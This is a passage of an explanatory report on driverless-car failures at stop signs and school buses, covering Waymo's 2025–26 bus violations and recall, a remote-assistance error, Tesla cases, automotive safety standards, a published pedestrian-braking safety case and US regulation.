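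As with ordinary stop signs, video taken from outside the car often can't show whether the car failed to recognise the stop arm or recognised it and drove on.

### The bus in Atlanta

In September 2025, WXIA-TV aired footage of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the manoeuvre. On 22 September the car, with no safety operator on board, approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front of the bus and drove away along its left side.

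On the way, the vehicle passed students getting off the bus. It also passed the bus's crossing arm, a bar that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bumper for the driver to see them, and then the extended stop arm.

Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. This could plausibly explain why the car set off, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. It does not explain why the car kept going, since it then crossed in front of the bus and drove past the arm, so the sign must have come into view. Even when the arm is hidden, a stopped school bus with children getting off strongly suggests that it is out.

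### What investigators ask for

To find out why a car passed a bus, investigators need its internal records. On 3 December 2025, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator asked Waymo for video of each incident from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. It wanted the video alongside the car's planned path, its speed and its predictions of where other road users would go. Where that didn't explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of what the software had perceived and planned. With these records, an investigator can work through the encounter in order:

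1. Check whether the stop arm was in the cameras' view, and for how long.
2. Find out whether the software reported an extended stop arm, and how far away the car was at that point.
3. Check whether the software kept the arm in force until it folded back.
4. Look at whether the planner intended to stay stopped, and whether another rule or a remote worker overrode it.

A car that stops and then drives on has usually recognised something, but not necessarily the sign. The Atlanta car may have stopped only because the bus was in its way.

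### Cars that moved to clear the way

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December, Waymo gave a different cause for a group of violations. The report describes features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

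On this account, the cars recognised the bus well enough to yield to it, and the failure came later. The features for clearing the way had existed before August without causing the problem, so testing the detector or the prediction software alone might not have revealed it. Engineers would have had to run the complete software on approaches to stopped buses and check that the car stayed still until the arm folded back.

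Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. The first violation it knows of from this cause occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but Waymo gives no location for the violation and says its own monitoring found it. NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped, so these may be separate incidents.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. A company committee approved an early software fix on 30 October, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The company said the sensors for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. That reduces the danger, but a child can still step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

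The December recall covered 3,067 cars, all owned by Waymo and already updated. It changed no software, so any test of the fix should count from the 17 November update, not from the recall. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district complained in January that violations had continued after both the update and the recall.

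### Austin asks Waymo to stay off the roads

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by 20 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) describes one in which a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have prevented most encounters with its buses, whether or not the software worked, but removed just over eight hours of service a day.

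On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had suspended service or developed a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo considered its fix sufficient and refused to suspend service during school hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers".

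In its November letter listing the 19 violations, the district had already pointed out that five happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* shows that the district was counting from a letter Waymo sent on 5 November, the day the rollout began, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, although a citation can arrive some time after the violation. By January every car had the update, so the violations that month involved the new software.

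### A remote worker answers "No"

When a driverless car's software can't determine what to do, it can request remote assistance, meaning information or advice from a person elsewhere who doesn't steer or brake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents independently of NHTSA, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

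Shortly before 8 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of an undivided street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

The Waymo sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, another car drove past in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and none crashed.

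The car's question suggests that its software had detected a possible school bus but could not confirm that the bus's signals were active. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain the agent's answer. The agent may have misread the question or seen an unclear picture. If the picture was unclear, it limited both the agent and the network, so asking the agent added little protection.

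The fix described in the recall addressed cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus, and would not have corrected a wrong answer sent from Michigan. The incident therefore shows that Waymo's cars were still passing buses after the fix, but not that the original fault had returned.

Remote workers who answer traffic questions all day can't be expected to be accurate enough to meet a strict requirement. Suppose cars ask for help in 1% of encounters and drive on after every wrong "No". To keep violations to one in 3.3 million encounters, the example requirement used for ordinary stop signs, the workers could give a wrong "No" at most once in 33,000 questions.

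A safer design would keep the car still until its own cameras detected the arm folding back, or until a second worker agreed that the signals were off. If each worker were wrong once in 500 questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 250,000. If the car asked in 1% of encounters, there would be one violation in 25 million encounters. But two workers looking at the same unclear image would often make the same mistake, so the second should see another camera's view or a later image.

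In a December letter, NHTSA had already told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and how it decides that a car may proceed. The answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

### Three causes of the same violation

| Case | What the car did | Cause given | Had it recognised the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Stopped, then drove around the bus | Waymo: lights and sign out of view | Not at first, by Waymo's account |
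| Faulty release, September to November 2025 | Slowed or stopped, then drove on | Waymo: the software moved the car to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Apparently yes |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, asked, then drove on | NTSB: a remote worker answered "No", probable cause still open | Uncertain, so it asked |

Each case needs a different remedy. A wider view or better use of context might have helped in Atlanta. The faulty release needed a change to the rule about blocking other vehicles. In January, either the remote worker needed a better picture or the car needed a stricter rule about when to act on the worker's answer.

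In other Waymo recalls, cars also detected a hazard or an instruction but responded badly. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's cameras, and the car drove forward into another vehicle. It did not retain the instruction after losing sight of the officer, a failure that sign memory prevents for ordinary signs.

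In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. In both cases, the cars would have passed a test of detection alone. When NHTSA opened an earlier investigation of Waymo in 2024, it set out to examine both how the cars detect traffic signs and signals and how they respond to them.

### The recall query and the disputed counts

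On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the November 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

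The query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall. Waymo may have retired some cars in the meantime, but neither the company nor NHTSA has publicly explained the difference.

The published counts of violations also differ, partly because they stop at different dates and count different things.

| Count | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations it linked to the faulty release, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
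| 19 | Austin school district | Violations from the start of the school year to 20 November 2025 |
| 20 | Austin school district | Citations by 1 December 2025 |
| 24 | Austin school district | Violations by mid-January 2026 |
| 6 | Atlanta public schools | Violations, as reported in November 2026 |
| 8 | NHTSA | Austin citations listed in the recall query, November 2026 |

News reports in November 2026 still gave Austin's total as 19, although the district had counted 24 by January. The figure of eight comes from *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny. The post also notes that NHTSA kept the incident total confidential, so nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can say how large the "majority" after the fix was.

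Waymo listed 12 citations and the Austin district counted 19 violations, so at least seven of the district's cases are missing from Waymo's list. Some may have happened after 14 November or never led to a citation. But if others were not caused by the August release, correcting it could not have prevented more like them.

### Whether the fix worked

Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. About nine school weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and 17 November 2025, and roughly 35 more, excluding holidays, passed before the query opened. If all the earlier incidents fell in those nine weeks and the cars met the same number of buses each week, the violation rate could have dropped by nearly three quarters and most incidents would still have come after the fix.

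Waymo's statement about citations makes that reading harder to accept. If the violations did end by the start of March, all the incidents after the November fix happened in about 12 school weeks. For those to be the majority, the weekly rate must have stayed above three quarters of the rate before the fix, which would mean that the fix did little and something later ended the violations. If violations instead continued after March, they were not being cited. Waymo and the schools may also have found a larger share of violations once they were looking for them.

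The Austin figures don't settle the question either. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) puts the average up to 20 November at 1.5 violations a week. The district counted five more by mid-January, or about one a week over roughly five school weeks. That drop could be chance, because even if the true rate had not changed, five or fewer of the 24 violations would fall in those weeks about 30% of the time.

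The number of times the vehicles encountered stopped school buses is missing. If a fleet doubles and its violations stay at one a week, each car is committing half as many violations around buses as before. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle. The count should include only stopped buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, and it should include each approach once.

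As in tests with ordinary signs, Waymo shouldn't base the count on what its own cars recognised. The school district could supply records of when and where its buses extended their stop arms. Matching those records against the positions of Waymo's cars would give the number of encounters, and video from the buses' cameras would show how many ended in a violation.

The rule of three shows how long such a check takes. Suppose that before the fix the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses a week (an invented figure) and committed 1.5 violations a week, a rate of 0.15%. Two weeks without a violation would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate was now below 0.15%, which is barely enough to conclude that it had improved. To show that the rate had fallen by 90%, the fleet would need 20,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 20 school weeks.

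A test that relies on citations needs more encounters because some violations are never cited. A citation usually requires a camera that recorded the car and someone who reviewed the video. If only half of all violations lead to a citation, 20,000 encounters without a citation provide about as much evidence as 10,000 that someone checked and found free of violations.

Before release, engineers can also replay recorded encounters through the new software. A recording becomes useless once the new software drives differently from the car that made it, but this is less of a problem when a car is waiting at a bus, because it should stay still. Engineers can replay every recorded violation from a point when the car is still stationary, and check that the new software doesn't move it before the stop arm folds back. The software should pass all of these tests, and also every encounter that the old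 software handled correctly.

Waymo rolled out the new software in stages, so between 5 and 17 November some cars had it while others drove the same streets with the old version. Comparing violations per bus encounter in the two groups would have been another way to test the update, controlling for season and traffic. But at 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have had only two or three in that period, too few to show a difference. Engineers could also have counted a more common warning sign, such as a car starting to plan a path past the bus and then cancelling it.

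A fix must also not leave cars waiting behind parked buses with nobody on board.

### Are Waymo's cars better than people around buses?

Checking Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers requires knowing how often each encounters a stopped school bus. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's buses recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Those totals don't show that people are worse, because far more human drivers than Waymo vehicles are on the road.

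If people committed 5,000 violations while Waymo's cars committed 24, Waymo's share would be about 0.5%. Its cars would then have done better than people only if they accounted for more than about 0.5% of encounters with stopped buses. Peña's claim was about the updated software, so a fair comparison would also leave out both groups' violations before 17 November.

Waymo's crash rate doesn't show whether its cars stop properly for school buses. Passing a stopped bus rarely causes a crash, so a car could do it many times without affecting that rate. KIOS cites two independent analyses that support the company's claim to crash less often than human drivers. On 12 January, the Waymo stopped for the bus, unlike the four drivers who passed it earlier, but then drove past while students were boarding.

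### Tesla's rolling stops

A fix is much easier to check when the carmaker only has to remove a feature, as Tesla had to in early 2022. It recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their Full Self-Driving software, then in beta testing, was programmed to roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. This happened only if the driver had enabled the function, the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

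A Tesla programmed to roll through stop signs had to recognise them first, so even perfect detection would not have prevented the behaviour. Tesla disabled the function with a software update. Engineers could confirm this by checking the software and driving through some all-way stops, without needing thousands of encounters.

### The Key Largo crash

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction near Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing one person standing beside it and badly injuring another. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

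Autopilot could not have stopped for the sign even if it had recognised it, because Tesla did not add that function until 2020. The driver was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Data that the plaintiffs' experts recovered from the car indicated that it had detected the parked SUV and a pedestrian before the crash, so detection was not the only problem, even for obstacles that Autopilot was supposed to recognise.

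In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

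In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, prompted by 58 incident reports. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the same figure. The reports mainly concern cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. This investigation is separate from the poor-visibility investigation described earlier.

Some drivers complained that the car did not stay stopped at a red light, and others that its display showed the wrong signal. A wrong display suggests that the software misread the light. A car that stopped and then moved off while the light was still red may have misread the light after stopping, or may have recognised it throughout and made a bad decision.

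For Full Self-Driving, investigators also have to know what the driver did. If the driver pressed the accelerator, as in Key Largo, the car may have run a light that the software would have stopped for. A count of violations may also miss the software's mistakes when drivers brake in time. To judge whether an update has made the system safer, NHTSA would therefore need to know how often drivers intervened at lights and stop signs, as well as the number of violations and encounters.

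## Safety standards and the written safety case

The investigations of Waymo and Tesla began after cars had broken traffic law, but a manufacturer has to judge before releasing a car whether the evidence for its sign detector is good enough. Published standards describe which risks engineers should consider and what work to do on each. The engineers then present their conclusions in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

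The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They classify failures by cause, so different standards can apply to the same missed stop sign.

| Why the car missed the sign | Standard that applies |
|---|---|
| A camera cable broke, or a programming mistake lost some frames | ISO 26262 |
| Everything worked as designed, but a branch hid half the sign | ISO 21448 |
| The training images included too few half-hidden signs | ISO/PAS 8800, alongside ISO 21448 |
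| An intruder altered the car's software | ISO/SAE 21434 |

A fifth standard, UL 4600, concerns the safety case for the whole vehicle.

### ISO 26262 and faults

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers electronics and software that malfunction because a part breaks or somebody made a design mistake. As Borg and colleagues explain in their 2019 review, engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how badly it could hurt someone. The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing.

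ISO 26262 rates the hazard of a robotaxi running a stop sign at level D because it could kill someone, the vehicle encounters stop signs on almost every trip, and nobody on board can brake. The rating drops to level B if a driver can easily brake in time.

A higher level mostly means stricter checks on how people designed and wrote the software. A neural network can pass those checks and still miss signs, even if its program has no mistakes and its processor calculates correctly. In workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg and colleagues confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of neural networks.

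The numerical targets also fit badly. For level D, the standard aims for fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A car that passes ten stop signs an hour and misses one in 3.3 million, as the example requirement allows, would miss a sign every 330,000 hours. That is about 300 times the target limit for dangerous hardware failures.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) calls high integrity levels a major hurdle for AI-based systems and proposes monitoring the network with a simpler program that engineers can verify. If the network fails without warning, the monitor detects the failure and puts the car into a safe state, so the safety argument can rely on the monitor. For stop signs, this works only if the monitor can detect when the network misses one, and as discussed earlier, an image of a branch covering a sign may look normal.

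### ISO 21448 and failures without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. These hazards can come from an insufficient specification, such as one that doesn't require the car to stop for a school bus's stop arm, or from insufficient performance, such as a detector that misses small signs.

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with stop-sign examples:

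| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A sign in full view on a clear day | A sign that a parked ambulance partly hides |
| Unknown | A situation nobody has considered, which the car would handle | A situation nobody has considered, in which the car would run the sign |

Engineers try to shrink both unsafe areas. For a known scenario such as the ambulance, they look for the conditions that trigger the failure, change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and test again. To find unknown scenarios, they test widely and watch for surprises. Each surprise becomes a known scenario and goes through the same process. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet an unsafe scenario they have not found, and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

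The standard leaves much of that decision to the company. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for pedestrian-braking software and points out that each organisation has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

ISO 21448 covers the car's own software and also remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions. Engineers should therefore use it to analyse failures like the one in Austin, where a remote assistant's wrong answer of "No" sent a Waymo past a school bus. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The British standards body BSI lists the 2022 edition as current but under review.

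### ISO/PAS 8800 and machine learning

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), to fill that gap. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is published with less formal agreement than a full international standard. In February 2026 ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision.

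According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the surrounding electronics and conventional software. For a stop-sign detector, engineers would apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network and its training images, and ISO 26262 to the camera's power supply and the brake controller.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources from which engineers derive safety requirements for the network, including the function it performs, the range of inputs it will receive and the weaknesses that appear in use. If cars start failing to detect signs on open barriers, for example, the engineers should add a requirement for such signs, collect images of them and test the network again.

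The ISO specification sets no limit on how often a detector may miss a stop sign. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the specification assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that this has not happened for level 3 automation. The error budget was an attempt at that translation for stop signs, and it relied on two guesses about traffic. The specification also leaves out the details of particular methods, such as the deep neural networks used in sign detectors.

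### Does a sticker count as a cyberattack?

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a company that follows it can leave deliberate attacks on signs out of its analysis. The developers of the pedestrian-braking software did so, and gave security a low priority because of this exclusion.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Engineers following it identify what an attacker could damage, trace possible routes of attack, rate the harm and feasibility of each, and decide how to reduce the risk. The standard clearly applies to someone who breaks into the car's software, but less obviously to someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign, since that attacker never touches the car.

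Stickers designed to fool a detector are better read as a cybersecurity threat, because the attacker deliberately corrupts information that the car needs to drive safely. This threatens a vehicle function just as an intrusion would. *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi, 2024) similarly discusses hidden and projected obstacles together with cybersecurity threats. But a security team that looks only for break-ins could overlook stickers, and the safety team could assume that the security team had dealt with them.

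The boundary between a performance problem and an attack also depends on motive. If a teenager covers half a stop sign with band stickers and a car misses it, the miss is a performance problem under ISO 21448, but if someone designed the same stickers to hide the sign from cars, it is an attack. The car fails in the same way in both cases, so it makes sense for one team to test both kinds of alteration.

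### UL 4600 and the AMLAS method

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists the subjects that a safety case must address, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance, but does not prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment* notes that UL 4600 explicitly covers adversarial weaknesses, so a company following it would have to address attacks such as stickers on signs. The paper's comparison of these standards finds that, even together, they do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

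For the machine-learning part of a safety case, the University of York developed a more detailed method called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Describe what the network must do for the whole system to be safe, such as finding stop signs in time for the car to stop.
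2. Turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and check that each set is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train and compare several networks, and record the reasons for choosing one.
5. Have people independent of the developers test the network on images the developers have never seen, with the aim of making it fail.
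6. Install the network in the complete system and test it there.

Each stage ends with a written argument that links its claims to the evidence. The argument is usually a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and test results at the bottom.

Hawkins and colleagues use road signs to show how hard it is to check that data is complete. Combining 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations. Engineers will rarely have images of them all, so they must record which are missing and explain why the gaps are acceptable. The stop sign alone has 392 combinations, so the 300 approaches per combination considered earlier would add up to 117,600 approaches.

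AMLAS starts from safety requirements that engineers have already set for the whole vehicle and assumes those requirements are correct. A flawless AMLAS safety case could therefore support a detector that is allowed to miss far too many stop signs. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that AMLAS does not fully address systems that keep learning while in use.

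### A published safety case for pedestrian braking

Carmakers rarely publish complete safety cases, so SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system mentioned above, is a useful example. It exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its radar detects objects that the car is on course to hit within four seconds, and a YOLOv5 detector then checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training images. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

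Borg and colleagues limited the operating conditions to a straight rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for these simple conditions, the AMLAS process required 34 documents and data sets. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Result on the verification images | Detector alone | With anomaly detector | Limit |
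|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Five-frame sequences within 80 m with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results |

The anomaly detector cut false detections by a factor of 14 but increased missed pedestrians by a factor of about 18. Most of the added misses involved one of the three simulated people in the verification images, a construction worker who was the only adult man. The system missed him in 3.8% of his images, up from 0.08%, while the rate for the woman stayed close to 0.1%. The training images contained no construction worker, so the anomaly detector probably rejected him because of his unfamiliar clothes.

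A similar safeguard for stop signs could reject an unusual but real sign, such as one held by a road worker. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake can cancel every later detection of that object. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Their published discussion of its main errors covers partly hidden pedestrians and distant children, but not the construction worker.

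The complete system braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian test scenarios, which were chosen from 2,430 possible combinations. It avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. The system never braked for the cones, cubes and other simple shapes used as false targets. But braking in all 25 scenarios is still compatible with a failure to brake in up to about 11% of similar scenarios.

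Simulated streets made the false targets unusually easy to reject. The scenes contained only objects the developers had added, so they lacked the variety found along a real road. Borg and colleagues identify this as a limit on their evidence. A stop-sign detector trained on such scenes could pass its false-detection test even if neither its training nor its test scenes included common roadside objects such as billboards.

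### The traffic-sign risk profile

*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) provides guidance for sign recognition at automation level 3 and above. It applies the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary NIST guide, to the whole life cycle of a sign-reading system.

Much of their advice concerns who is responsible for what:

- A named person should answer for any failure to comply with the law.
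- A risk specialist should keep a register of every known risk, with its likelihood, its possible harm and the person responsible for it.
- Testers should record their plans and both the expected and actual results.
- Anyone who finds a new risk should report it immediately, because a failure could kill someone.
- The company should tell the public about serious risks that it has not yet fixed, and give people a way to report incidents.

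In one public survey, 56.6% of users said seeing test data would make them more comfortable with the technology. Publishing the data would also let outsiders check a safety case.

NIST hosts the profile on its website, but the profile is not a NIST standard. It is dated December 2023, is numbered version 0.0 and is described in its own text as a thesis. Its table of legal requirements and voluntary standards includes ISO standards for sensor data and maps and an American rule on occupant protection, but not ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. The profile is a useful checklist for organising the work, but a company cannot cite it as proof that a detector is safe.

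### A short safety case for a stop-sign detector

The example below applies these methods to the imaginary fleet of 6,000 cars from the error budget, now operating as robotaxis. The fleet passes a million stop signs a day.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Missed stop signs and false stops together cause no more than about two injury crashes a year | The claims below, with measurements of how often other vehicles are crossing or following closely |
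| Operating conditions | The cars carry passengers only on surveyed streets, on dry days, at up to 35 mph, and stop safely if conditions change | Track tests in rain, fog and dusk just outside these limits |
| Data | The images cover every kind of stop sign on these streets, including hand-held, bus-mounted and partly hidden ones | Counts for each condition, a second check of the labels, and a search for signs that appear in both training and test sets |
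| Performance | The system confirms the sign at least 65 m before the line, and keeps it confirmed, in all but one of 3.3 million encounters. It makes at most one false stop per 100,000 km | Ten million independent encounters without a miss, checked against a list of signs made without the detector, and a count of false stops |
| Robustness | Dirt, glare, damage, stickers and parked vans do not push the miss rate above that limit | Tests with measured amounts of covering, stickers designed against this detector, and a check of whether the map supplies the signs it misses |
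| Monitoring | The company discovers misses quickly and suspends the service if they become too frequent | Trials with deliberately covered signs, and monthly counts from video and maps |

Under the error budget's assumptions, the permitted misses would cause about one injury crash a year. The permitted false stops would cause about one more, since the fleet drives 280,000 km a day and each false stop has about a 0.1% chance of hurting someone.

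The top claim depends on all the others. If this system included SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, a good result for the sign detector alone would not support the performance claim. Engineers would have to test the two together, because the anomaly detector could discard signs that the sign detector had found.

The evidence is weakest for signs the fleet has not met before. If the ten million encounters involve only 10,000 different signs, the upper limit on the miss rate for a new sign is the one in 3,300 calculated earlier, which is a thousand times too high. Restricting the cars to surveyed streets helps, but new signs can still appear there. Even if the cars never missed a familiar sign, the evidence would support the claim only if new signs made up no more than one encounter in 1,000.

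The company could measure that share using survey cars with human drivers. If the share were one in 100, the company would need either evidence from ten times as many different signs or a weaker top claim. It could also make its automated cars slow down near roadworks, where new signs are most likely.

### Can a company argue its way to any conclusion?

Critics object that the people who write a safety case have usually already decided that the product is safe. They choose the claims, tests and limits, so they can select evidence that supports their decision and leave out the rest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned about this bias and recommends that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe.

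In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

SMIRK was not built for sale, yet the limit in its table of results is looser than the one in its written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the table allows 3%. With the anomaly detector running, 2.3% failed, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement. This could be a simple mistake, but a company under pressure to launch could change a limit in the same way.

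The required accuracy of 93% has a similar weakness. Borg and colleagues took it from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in simulation that it suited their system. They did not derive it from the number of people the system might injure.

Independent reviewers can catch such problems if they see both the original requirements and the full results. They should be able to ask for new tests, and their pay should not depend on approval. Because SMIRK was open, any careful reader could see that the limit had changed. But the companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A reviewer of a commercial system would need to know who made each decision and be able to question them.

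Reviewers can share the company's assumptions, so the case also needs road measurements that could prove it wrong. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators and ties each one to a claim in the safety case. For the imaginary fleet, the performance claim implies about nine missed signs a month. If the claim were true, 20 or more misses would occur in only about one month in 800, so a count that high would be strong evidence against it.

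The count has to come from someone who can find misses that the car did not record, as in Austin, where the school district kept its own count of violations. Before the service starts, the company should also publish the limit and what it will do if the fleet exceeds it. Otherwise, it could set the limit at 25 after the fleet has already had 20 misses.

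## What regulators require of perception

Several of the rules described below require an automated car to obey traffic law, which includes stopping at stop signs. None requires a manufacturer to prove, before a car goes on sale or a robotaxi service starts, that the car detects a specified percentage of stop signs. The European Union tests whether cars read road signs, but only speed-limit signs.

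The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its car meets the federal standards and the government checks afterwards. The EU and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves each model before sale. The authority appoints a test laboratory, called a technical service, to carry out or witness the tests.

### The United States

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards but does not approve cars before they go on sale. It buys and tests some of the cars afterwards. None of the standards requires a test of whether a car recognises road signs, so a company can sell a driver-assistance system without showing anyone how many stop signs it misses.

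The closest federal standard is No. 127, on automatic emergency braking, which will require new cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians ahead. A car passes if it avoids hitting the target, and the standard does not cover signs. Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports a proposal to move the deadline to September 2031, but despite the headline, the extension is not yet final. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

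The existing standards do restrict driverless cars in other ways, by requiring equipment meant for human drivers, such as mirrors. A company whose car lacks that equipment needs an exemption, and it can be investigated for not getting one even if no one has checked how well its cars read signs. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox got an exemption in summer 2026. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis in Austin because, according to Karl Bode of Techdirt, Tesla did not go through the exemption process.

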